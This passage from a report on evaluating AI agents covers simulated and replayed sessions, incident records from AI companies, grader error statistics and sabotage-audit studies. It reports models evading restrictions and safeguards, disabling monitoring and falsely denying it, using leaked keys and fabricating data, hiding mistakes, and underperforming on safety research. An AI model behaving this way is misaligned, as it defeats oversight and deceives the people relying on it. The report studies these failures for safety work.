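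### Did the models know?

Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the early Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% without reasoning and 17.1% with it. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this shows little because the researchers couldn't see its chain of thought.

A model may suspect a test because its surroundings look fake or because the task itself is unusual. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues then collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, had a model summarise each task, and ran those tasks through the simulation. They then showed models a real session alongside a simulated one and asked which was the test.

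The early Opus 4.5 was right 62% of the time, and the other two models in this part of the study, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, did worse than chance. GPT-5 did not take part. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing for ordinary work. But all three models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often explaining that the situation was more sensitive than those in the real sessions.

More realistic tools won't solve that second problem. A job that gives a model a chance to weaken a safety monitor will look unusual however natural the file listings are. This matters less if real jobs of the same kind would make models equally suspicious, because they would then behave similarly in both. That is difficult to check until companies give models such jobs.

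We also can't estimate a failure rate for real work from the study. When an assistant refused or said it might be in a test, the model running the scenario could rewind the conversation and try another approach. This is a sensible way to search for sabotage, but it makes the rate of any behaviour depend on whether the researchers count only the last attempt, count every attempt separately, or count a scenario if at least one attempt showed the behaviour.

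### Rebuilding fifty real sessions

A later experiment compared each rebuilt session with the real session it came from. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, collected 50 Claude Code sessions from people doing safety research on a fellowship programme. For each one, they gave Petri only the first message from the user and had it re-create the rest. (Two researchers from the AISI study also worked on this one, and Anthropic provided most of the computing power.)

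The model under test then saw the original and the re-creation, cut off before the user's second message, and had to pick the more realistic one. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, giving 100 judgements per model. As in OpenAI's test, 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart.

Two methods aim to make the re-creations more convincing. In critique refinement, a copy of the model under test criticises each simulated message or tool response, the simulator revises it, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. The second method, DISH, runs the model under test inside a real agent program such as Claude Code and intercepts its messages. The model sees the program's real instructions and tool definitions, but another model still writes the tool responses.

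Critique refinement raised the realism score by 11 to 26 percentage points across four models. DISH raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of them but didn't help on Claude Opus 4.7. Using both was no more reliable than using the better one alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, neither method alone brought the score to 20%, so these models recognised the original at least four times in five.

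OpenAI's simulator scored far better, at 49.5%, but it had a much easier starting point. It was given the real conversation up to the final turn, the recorded tool responses and the actual code, whereas Petri had to invent a whole project from one message. The two studies also used different judges and models. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same sessions with the same judge, which neither study did.

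The AISI study had also reported better results for ordinary tasks, with the best model right only 62% of the time. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations. But AISI gave its simulator a summary of the whole task instead of the opening message, which could explain some of the difference.

All these realism scores depend on a language model's opinion, which Ahlqvist and colleagues found reason to treat with caution. A model sometimes judged A more realistic than B, B more realistic than C, and C more realistic than A, which is inconsistent with any single scale of realism.

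### Does more realism change behaviour?

Ahlqvist and colleagues also applied critique refinement to 149 invented scenarios and scored how concerning the models' behaviour was. After refinement, the behaviour was more concerning for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and less so for GPT-5.5. The refined scenarios were longer and built up more gradually to any opportunity for misbehaviour.

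Part of the increase came from Opus 4.8 misreporting its own work. It told one user that it had sent a notice to two people when it had no email tool and had only written a file. The number of scenarios in which it scored at least 5 out of 10 for misreporting or a related fault rose from 5 to 14. Across the same scenarios, the share that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 6% to 46%. The researchers attribute the change to the length and detail of the work, since the original versions were often too short for the fault to appear. This is a good reason to test research agents on long sessions even if the simulation is imperfect.

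GPT-5.5's improvement is less clear. In one scenario, it monitored pollution at a power station. In the original version, it found falsified reports and alerted the regulator, then alerted it again after a director told it to stand down. In the refined version, there was no order to stand down and a manager was available, so GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. The refined version is more like ordinary work, but it doesn't test GPT-5.5 under the same pressure.

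The researchers measured this drift by scoring how closely each session followed its original instructions. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 as they made the scenarios more realistic. Realism also improved among the scenarios that stayed close to their instructions, so drift doesn't explain all of the improvement. But an evaluator who revises a test to look more natural should check that it still contains the situation it was meant to test.

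### Choosing between them

| | Replay with simulated tools | Re-created task |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The request and earlier work are real, but later tool responses may be invented | The request may be real, but somebody or something has to invent or rebuild the rest |
| Control | Changing one detail may contradict the recorded session | The builder can change one detail and keep the others the same |
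| Safety | The candidate's commands may run in a container, and the simulator may read live services | A language model can write every response, so that no command runs at all |

Replay is better for estimating how often a fault occurs in ordinary work, especially when most of the work happens inside a repository that the evaluator can restore. It is less useful when the outcome depends on a shared cluster, other people's jobs or a service that has since changed. For those sessions, the evaluator could build a small working cluster with disposable jobs. This would take more labour than asking a language model to imitate a cluster, but cancelled jobs would stay cancelled, and the cluster would reject commands for the same reasons as the real system.

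Both methods carry risks. A container protects other systems only if the candidate can't get out of it, and OpenAI's auditing agents have found models trying to cross such boundaries. Read-only access carries a smaller risk. For example, if the simulator passes on a search that contains a password, the service receives the password even though nothing on it changes. In its later description of its method, OpenAI mentions the repository snapshot and the recorded tool calls but not network access, which many sessions may not need.

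Evaluators can also combine the two methods. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe LURE, which replays real agent sessions and then adds a test request at the end. This helps evaluators find out how a model would respond to a particular temptation in the middle of real work. It can't show how often that temptation would arise, because the evaluator chose the request.

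## What has the record of models at work inside AI companies shown?

Records from inside AI companies show agents exceeding their permissions to finish a job, hiding mistakes and switching off monitoring. Some of this behavior surprised companies that had already tested the models. But the published record is small, and most of it comes from OpenAI, which decides what to release. Many of the best-known cases also happened during training or testing, so they are limited evidence of how models behave in ordinary staff work.

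### The model that OpenAI paused

The long-running model whose internal use OpenAI paused in 2026 first became known for disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and blames much of the trouble on that persistence. Earlier models would stop and go back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

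In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model being trained. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat app, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published its result.

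In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, and the model deliberately worked around it. It was open about this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests may have missed these failures because tests designed for models that work for shorter periods can end too soon. If a test had stopped the contest run after 20 minutes, nothing would have left the isolated environment, and a grader who checked only whether anything had left would have passed the model. A grader who also looked for failed attempts might have noticed a warning sign. OpenAI doesn't say how long its earlier tests ran or what their graders looked for, so it is hard to know whether better grading alone would have caught the failures.

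OpenAI found the problems during limited internal use. But it describes the contest entry as part of an internal evaluation and the other case as a "scenario", so neither is clearly an example of an agent misbehaving on work that a colleague needed.

The contest entry was also unusually easy to notice, because the model posted it in public. The AI blogger thezvi observes that these models seem to break out of their environments largely to announce that they have finished a task. If they also do so for other reasons, people may not have found out.

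### What OpenAI changed

Many safeguards for AI assistants check one action at a time. Over hours or days, an agent can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

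OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the model to remember them better. It built new tests from the failures and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This is useful evidence for re-creating incidents as tests, but OpenAI gives no figures. It also changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls before restoring access, so the effect of each change is unclear.

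OpenAI tested the new safeguards on a small set of environments where the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine, and failed only because the command timed out. That might be a minor problem on a disposable machine but a serious one on a machine running somebody's experiment, so the severity rating depends on details that outsiders can't check.

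OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This result covers only behaviour that its monitoring could catch.

Transformer notes that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the contest incident, and that two months before disclosing it, the company celebrated the same model's mathematics without mentioning any misalignment. But OpenAI withdrew the model when no law required it to, and one employee thought it a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system even though doing so hurt its own research.

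### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two cases from October 2026 are clearer examples of misbehaviour in real staff work. In the first, on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching Slack's history, and it treated this as a reason to disable automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

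In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program to a new set-up. The agent removed the program's monitoring so that the code would match a reference version. It then told the programmer that it had not removed the monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

Both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation". The agents may have followed instructions too zealously, or the models may have a more specific tendency to avoid monitoring. In *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Ghaffary (2026) adds that OpenAI is assessing whether the cases reflect a wider pattern, and that it listed no affected parties outside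 the company.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If an agent is too eager to match a reference version, it should remove any extra component, such as a tool that measures speed, about as readily as it removes a monitor. If it tends to avoid monitoring, it should remove monitors more often than other extra components. Staff records may not contain enough similar cases to compare, so telling the explanations apart probably requires purpose-written tests. OpenAI is developing some for the tendency to evade monitoring. Such tests could also examine the false denial, which over-literal obedience doesn't explain very well. But models also misreport ordinary work, so the denial isn't strong evidence of a wish to escape oversight.

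The Slack case is a good argument for using complete records of real work. An instruction that made sense for one part of a job caused a failure in a later part, and someone writing a test from scratch would have had to think of that combination. Replay could preserve it, as long as the prefix included the earlier instruction. A task re-created only from the session's opening request might well omit that instruction.

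OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Besides being a safety problem, this could skew estimates of how often agents misbehave. Those estimates normally come from monitored work, so they would omit these runs, and there is no reason to assume the runs were typical.

### How does OpenAI decide what to report?

OpenAI discloses cases like these under a system it introduced on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. This definition covers many failures that harm nobody and that a company might not treat as security incidents.

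That distinction had recently caused trouble for OpenAI. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, Reuters had reported in early September that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in the spring. OpenAI knew about this but chose not to disclose it. The company said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised to develop criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

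Under the framework, any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether OpenAI should publish it. They place each case in one of three tracks:

- Cases that need little further investigation, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days.
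- Complex cases, which have no fixed timetable.

The attack on Hugging Face would have gone into the third track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. The most serious incidents may therefore still take the longest to reach the public. There are reasonable grounds for this delay, since an investigation may involve other companies, but it limits what the deadlines achieve.

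ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that OpenAI used to wait until it could report several incidents together or include them in a new model's system card. Under the framework, it can publish a case before it has fully explained or fixed the behaviour. Each report describes what happened, any harm, and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour.

The process seems to have become faster. The October cases were public by 20 October, within 12 business days of the incidents, while the oldest of the six cases that OpenAI published with the framework was from October 2025, about eleven months before publication. But two quick reports don't show that OpenAI publishes every case it should, and the framework lets the company decide which cases to publish.

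### Training, testing and staff work

IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes* says OpenAI detected the cases in the first six reports during training or evaluation. The table lists them with the two October cases, which came from staff work.

| Behaviour | Model | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Writing itself instructions to ignore its developer | Unreleased model in the Astra family | Training |
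| Writing itself instructions to hide mistakes | GPT-5.6 Sol | Training |
| Using other people's access keys, then inventing data | Unreleased model | Training or evaluation |
| Uploading files to the internet without permission so that its tools could use them | Unreleased models | Training or evaluation |
| Leaving notes for other agents in an internal software repository | Several agents | Training |
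| Sharing files through a public website when the task allowed only local files | Group of agents | Training or evaluation |
| Disabling security alerts | GPT-6.1 Sol | Staff coding work |
| Removing monitoring and denying it | GPT-6 Astra | Staff coding work |

The first two reports concern the summaries that models write during long tasks and then use to continue the work. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* gives the most detail. In 27 summaries, the unreleased Astra model added instructions unrelated to its task, including one telling the next instance to ignore messages from the developer. This happened on 18 July 2026, and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August. OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare and found no obvious way that training had rewarded it.

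The instructions from GPT-5.6 Sol were more clearly connected to the work. One agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Another noticed that the versions of some sources didn't match their labels, and told its continuation not to mention it. If a grader sees only the final answer, a model may score better by hiding such a problem than by admitting it. That could explain why the behaviour appeared in training, though confirming this would require an experiment.

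In the third case, a model looking for a company's earnings figures searched public code for exposed access keys and used them without permission. One key worked, but the model still didn't get the figures, so it made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. OpenAI found out ten days later.

Most of the other cases began with limits on what an agent could do with its tools. In October 2025, a model uploaded a file in order to cite it while OpenAI was testing how well the model could cite public data, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In April 2026, a group of agents working on a spreadsheet couldn't open one another's local files, so one put the spreadsheet on a public website for the others to download. Mediafax reports that a badly configured file system contributed to the problem. OpenAI repaired the file system and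 later turned off live internet access during training.

In another case, agents in separate training runs read each other's messages in a shared repository and used them to improve their answers. This could mislead evaluators about a model's ability as well as its behaviour. For example, if one of 100 agents solves a problem and 39 others solve it after reading its notes, an evaluator might conclude that each agent had about a 40% chance of solving it, despite having seen only one independent success. OpenAI warns that such communication can undermine the assumption that examples in training and evaluation are independent.

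None of these six cases shows how agents behave when a researcher delegates a normal job. The Hugging Face attack also began in a test, and Transformer reports that OpenAI was using versions of its models without their usual safeguards in that test. Evaluators can still use these cases to decide what to look for in staff sessions. For instance, the false claim about the removed monitor resembles the earlier cases of concealment in training, although one similar case isn't enough to show that training caused the false claim.

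### Why case reports give no failure rate

OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual instances and don't show how often misalignment occurs. According to Global News, it also said the first six reports weren't a complete account of known cases and didn't reflect the full range or severity of incidents the framework covers.

Case reports don't provide enough information to calculate a failure rate. They include an incident only if somebody notices it, flags it and persuades the investigators that it deserves publication, so the total number of failures is unknown. They also don't give the number of sessions in which a failure could have occurred.

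Consider two models, with invented numbers:

| | Sessions | Sessions with a fault | True rate | Share of faults that lead to a report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| Model B | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 5 |

A model can have half as many incident reports as another but fail ten times as often. Better monitoring can also make a company's record look worse, because it finds more of the existing faults. Comparing companies by their published incidents is unwise, since a company that publishes none may have careful agents, poor monitoring or a policy of not disclosing them. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

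One of the six reports includes a rate. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold drop is encouraging, but the figures are rates per summary during training, so they can't be used as rates per session in staff work. The drop could also partly reflect differences in the training tasks or in what the monitor caught.

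### What live monitoring leaves out

A company can calculate rates from its own staff records because it knows how many sessions there were. But comparing two models' rates can still be misleading, because staff give a more capable model different work. In the following example, also invented, a new model behaves better than the old one on both short and long jobs, but staff give it many more long jobs.

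| | Alerts per 1,000 short jobs | Alerts per 1,000 long jobs | Share of jobs that are long | Alerts per 1,000 jobs overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 20 | 5% | 2.9 |
| New model | 1 | 10 | 50% | 5.5 |

The overall alert rate nearly doubles, even though the new model halves the rate for each kind of job. The company could compare jobs of similar length, but the old model may never have attempted the hardest new ones. The alert rate could also fall without any change in the model, because staff may write more careful instructions or stop delegating risky work after an incident.

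The two models' safeguards may also differ, and when a safeguard blocks an action, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. For example, if the system stops an agent from deleting a shared folder, the agent might have been about to check who owned the folder, or it might have deleted it and told the user that nothing had happened. A reviewer would want to treat these cases very differently but couldn't tell them apart from the record.

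Blocking an action can also cause misbehaviour. The model that OpenAI paused worked around a safeguard only after it had blocked the model's first attempt. Strong safeguards could therefore lead to fewer harmful outcomes but more recorded attempts at evasion. A developer who only counted these attempts might conclude that the model had become worse.

A company needs a simulation to find out what an agent might have done next, because removing safeguards from live systems would usually be reckless.

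All of this depends on monitors detecting the misbehaviour, and OpenAI accepts that its monitors may miss some. A falling alert rate is therefore most informative when the company has kept the monitor and safeguards the same and can show that staff were still giving the model similar work.

### What do the records show about research ability?

The same records can show how well models do research, and the paused model is an unusually good example. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry after the model published its learning-rate schedule, but other contestants had already seen it. OpenAI reports that six later record-setting entries cited it, and that the number of training steps fell from 3,030 in the first of them to 2,890 in the last. Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of these entries while another company, Prime Intellect, was evaluating it.

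This is stronger evidence than a company's own opinion of its model, because people outside OpenAI used the method and could measure the result. The later entries may have included other improvements, so this one may not account for the whole reduction. But a striking success, like a striking failure, is a single case. It doesn't show how many of the model's other research ideas were useless, or how much help the model needed to produce a good one.

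Some companies publish figures that cover much more of their work, but these don't all measure ability. Transformer mentions that the share of computing power used to write internal AI code at OpenAI has increased a hundredfold. This figure measures how much the company uses its models. A company might use a model more because it has become better or cheaper, or because managers have told staff to use it.

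Anthropic's automation index, which rated Claude as leading 26% of the work in August 2026, comes closer to measuring research ability. But because it tracks the company's actual work, it can rise either because Claude has improved or because Anthropic is doing more of the kinds of work Claude already did well. For example, if Claude can lead 40% of data-processing tasks and 10% of experimental-design tasks, and the company goes from doing equal amounts of each to doing four times as much data processing as experimental design, the total would rise from 25% to 34% without any improvement in Claude. A fixed set of past tasks would remove this effect but would gradually become less representative of current research.

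An agent can also lead a task and get it wrong, and its own account of the work is poor evidence of success. The OpenAI model that invented earnings figures would have appeared to complete its task if nobody had checked the source, and so would the agent that claimed to have kept the monitor. Anyone rating an agent's research should therefore inspect the code, data and results, which takes much longer than reading the agent's summary.

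The more basic weakness is that Anthropic builds Claude, designed the scale, rates the work and holds the records. It has a commercial interest in Claude looking useful, and it might reasonably disagree with an outsider about what counts as assisting and what counts as leading. Even if Anthropic applies its definitions consistently and the upward trend is real, the 26% figure could be too high or too low.

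Anthropic's earlier test of research judgement had a similar problem, because a Claude model judged the next steps that other Claude models suggested. If the judge favored suggestions that resembled its own reasoning, the test would have overstated how well Claude did against people. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview would be more trustworthy than either score if this bias affected both models equally, but one model's suggestions could have resembled the judge's reasoning more closely than the other's.

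Outside researchers could check these ratings by scoring a random sample of the same tasks without knowing which model had done the work or how Anthropic had rated it. They would also need to check whether the results held up later, because a proposed experiment can look sensible to every reviewer and still waste a month of computing time.

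## How can anyone tell that a session went wrong?

A real session doesn't come with a known right answer, as a coding test can, so somebody has to decide afterwards whether the agent did anything wrong. This is manageable for common faults that show up in the agent's actions, but much harder for rare faults and for research where nobody yet knows the right result.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an example from a simulation of the company's internal coding work. A user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. OpenAI's monitor flagged this as severe because the conversation contained no explicit permission to extract the token. But some engineers might expect a debugging agent to extract it, and the user could have given approval outside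 the recorded conversation.

### Writing and checking a grader

An evaluator begins by defining the fault clearly enough that two people would apply the definition the same way. Suppose 3 of 40 tests fail and the agent tells the user that the main tests pass. The grader's instructions for "lying about tools" need to make clear whether that counts, preferably with examples of what does and doesn't.

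People then label a sample of sessions without seeing the grader's labels, and the grader labels the same sample. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the grader's sensitivity, s, which is the share of faulty sessions that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, which is the share of good sessions that it flags by mistake. If the evaluator rewrites the grader's instructions to fix some of the mistakes, the final version must be tested on a fresh sample, because it will look too good on the old one. The evaluator then freezes the instructions, the grading model and its settings.

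The reference labels can also be wrong. OpenAI has a test of whether a monitor can tell that an agent acted without the user's consent. Staff read the longer sessions in which the monitor seemed to have missed such a case, and found that most of the misses came from flaws in the test. In some sessions, the agent relied on approval that the user gave in a later message, which the monitor couldn't see. In others, the monitor and the grader that supplied the reference labels disagreed about which file operation needed approval.

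For their ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards. They warn that the graders may be imperfect but don't publish their error rates, so outsiders can't tell what share of the flagged replies were faulty.

### Why most flags can be wrong

If a fault is rare, even a very accurate grader can be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 replies are faulty, and the grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. It would then flag 9 faulty replies and about 100 good ones.

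| Replies | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Good | 99,990 | about 100 | about 99,890 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 109 | about 99,891 |

Only 9 of the 109 flags are correct, about 8%. An evaluator who reported the share of sessions flagged as the prevalence would overstate it elevenfold. With these error rates, the flagged share is too high whenever the true prevalence is below about 1%, and too low above that.

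An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. If p is the true prevalence, the flagged share q consists of the faulty replies that the grader catches and the good ones that it wrongly flags:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for model graders. In the example, q is 0.10899%, so p = 0.00899%/89.9% = 0.01%, or 10 per 100,000.

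The evaluator has to estimate s and f from human labels, though, and for a rare fault a small error in f ruins the result:

| Assumed f | Assumed s | Estimated prevalence per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (correct) | 90% (correct) | 10 |
| 0.09% | 90% | 21 |
| 0.11% | 90% | −1 |
| 0.10% | 81% | 11 |

An error of a tenth in f, the false-positive rate, either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible. The same error in s changes the estimate by only about a tenth. The error in f matters more because f is nearly equal to q, so even a small error is large compared with the difference between them.

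To estimate f to within about a tenth of its value, people would have to label roughly 100,000 good replies. Real validation sets can be far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked a grader that decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The grader was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which puts f at about 3%. Even if it had been right on all 94, its true false-positive rate could plausibly have been 3%. A sample this small can't show whether a grader is accurate enough to measure something that happens 10 times in 100,000.

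The sample also has to resemble the traffic the grader will label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient validation set will be misleading if the grader makes more mistakes on some kinds of content than on others. For instance, a set of clear-cut cases would make the grader look better than it is on ordinary work.

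The share of replies flagged limits how high the false-positive rate can be. OpenAI's grader labelled 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as extremist, so its false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.0046%, far below the 0.1% in the example. But most of those labels could still be wrong.

A good solution is to have people read all the flagged replies, so that the evaluator no longer needs to know f. In the example, they would read 109 replies and confirm 9. Dividing 9 by the sensitivity of 90% gives the right answer of 10. The evaluator still has to estimate the sensitivity, which is difficult because the missed case is among almost 100,000 unflagged replies. Reading 1,000 of those at random would have only a 1% chance of finding it.

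Evaluators can instead plant invented faults and count how many the grader catches, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. OpenAI has to rely on such tests for the highest level of its severity scale, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside these tests, its monitor has assigned that level only by mistake. Souly and colleagues had no confirmed sabotage in their simulated AI company, which made it hard to tune their grader, so they relied on people reading the transcripts.

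*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for agents that handle transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. When a grader's sensitivity is that low, a flag rate close to zero is almost no evidence that defects are rare.

### Why is research harder to grade?

Suppose an agent spends a week testing whether a training method makes models more honest, and reports that it doesn't. Checking this properly could mean repeating the experiment, which might take weeks. A reviewer could look for mistakes in the record instead, but the record might look the same whether the agent chose a bad setting by accident or to sabotage the work. A reviewer who knows less about the subject than the model does may also accept a bad choice or become suspicious of a good one.

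*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can detect sabotage, using an expert human researcher in place of a misaligned model. The researcher investigated 10 new AI safety questions honestly, then repeated the work while aiming to reach a wrong main conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones.

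Twenty-five auditors did 104 audits, each with up to 90 minutes of active work. They had the final report, the code, the results, and a log of commands and file changes. They could use AI assistants and run experiments with unlimited computing power. They knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged.

The auditors did little better than chance. Their median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones. If one audit of each kind were picked at random, the sabotaged record would have the higher estimate about 59% of the time (this measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 50%). The 95% interval for that figure ran from 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have been unable to tell the records apart.

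The auditors were also poor at finding what the researcher had done. The 12 records contained 33 acts of sabotage, and auditors fully identified a given act only 17% of the time. Sixteen of the 33 were not even partly identified by any auditor.

One example shows why sabotage was so hard to recognise. The researcher was testing a way of planting a hidden behaviour in a model and was allowed to write the beginning of the model's replies. The researcher deliberately didn't use this option, which made the method appear to fail. An honest researcher could easily have overlooked the option.

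Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of research were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the audits that rated sabotage at least 50% likely would be right. With so many false alarms, an AI company could hardly stop work on every project its auditors flagged.

The best AI auditors probably did somewhat better than people, even though they couldn't run experiments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage, while GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and fully identified 26%. With so few experiments in the study, the advantage over people could still be luck. All the human and AI reports combined failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 acts.

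Surprising results weren't a reliable warning sign either. Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the honest results of six of the experiments, and only about 40% of the predictions were fully correct. A reviewer who investigated every unexpected result would therefore investigate a lot of honest work.

The experiment may have been harder for auditors than real cases would be, because the saboteur had already seen the honest results. Shenoy and colleagues also think that auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better. Because the saboteur was a person, the auditors had no chain of thought to read. Shenoy and colleagues summarise another 2026 study, *RSI Control*, in which agents tried to corrupt the training of a successor model, and access to the agents' reasoning made detection easier.

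Reviewers who see only a finished paper have a much harder time spotting flaws than the auditors, who had the code and logs. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether auditors could find four kinds of flaw in AI-run research, such as trying many analyses and reporting only the best. They were significantly more accurate on all four when they had the logs and code as well as the paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) adds that if an AI system invented some of the experiments in its paper, AI reviewers reading only the text could not tell.

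Evaluators can sometimes detect a problem across many sessions without being able to say which ones went wrong. According to Shenoy and colleagues, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than matched tasks without that framing. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and sessions where the model wrote that it intended to withhold help. A grader looking at only one of the remaining failures might reasonably have called it an honest mistake.

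### Can graders trust the chain of thought?

Graders often need to read a model's chain of thought to tell a mistake from a deception, but outside graders usually can't see it. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately performs badly on safety research. Its actions alone may not show whether it was unwilling or unable to do better.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, and that reasoning must be readable and reflect how the model actually reached its answer. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must improve on watching the actions alone. Readable reasoning can still be misleading, for example when a model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification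 for it.

The best-known check of a monitor against a recorded incident was made after the incident, and it relies on OpenAI's own claim. The company says its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running.

Newer models may be harder to catch this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, this was mostly because its reasoning was shorter and sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared the two models on longer chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap disappeared.

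In tests with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as an ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate concealment, but a grader that relies on the model's own description could easily treat the two models differently.

Astra also has much more control over its reasoning text. OpenAI told models to follow certain instructions while they reasoned, such as avoiding particular words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 hardly ever (1.7%). Davies and Bearman point out that a model with this ability won't necessarily use it to mislead anyone. When OpenAI told Astra to hide sabotage, it sometimes evaded monitors, but it almost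 never got past one that saw the full trajectory and was designed to catch as much as possible, even if that meant many false alarms.

Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has also raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible. One possible cause is training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways models could become harder to monitor, including developers accidentally letting the chain of thought affect the grades a model receives in training. A model could then learn to write reasoning that looks good without behaving any better. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, and is still investigating the cause.

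### Did GPT-6 Astra misbehave less?

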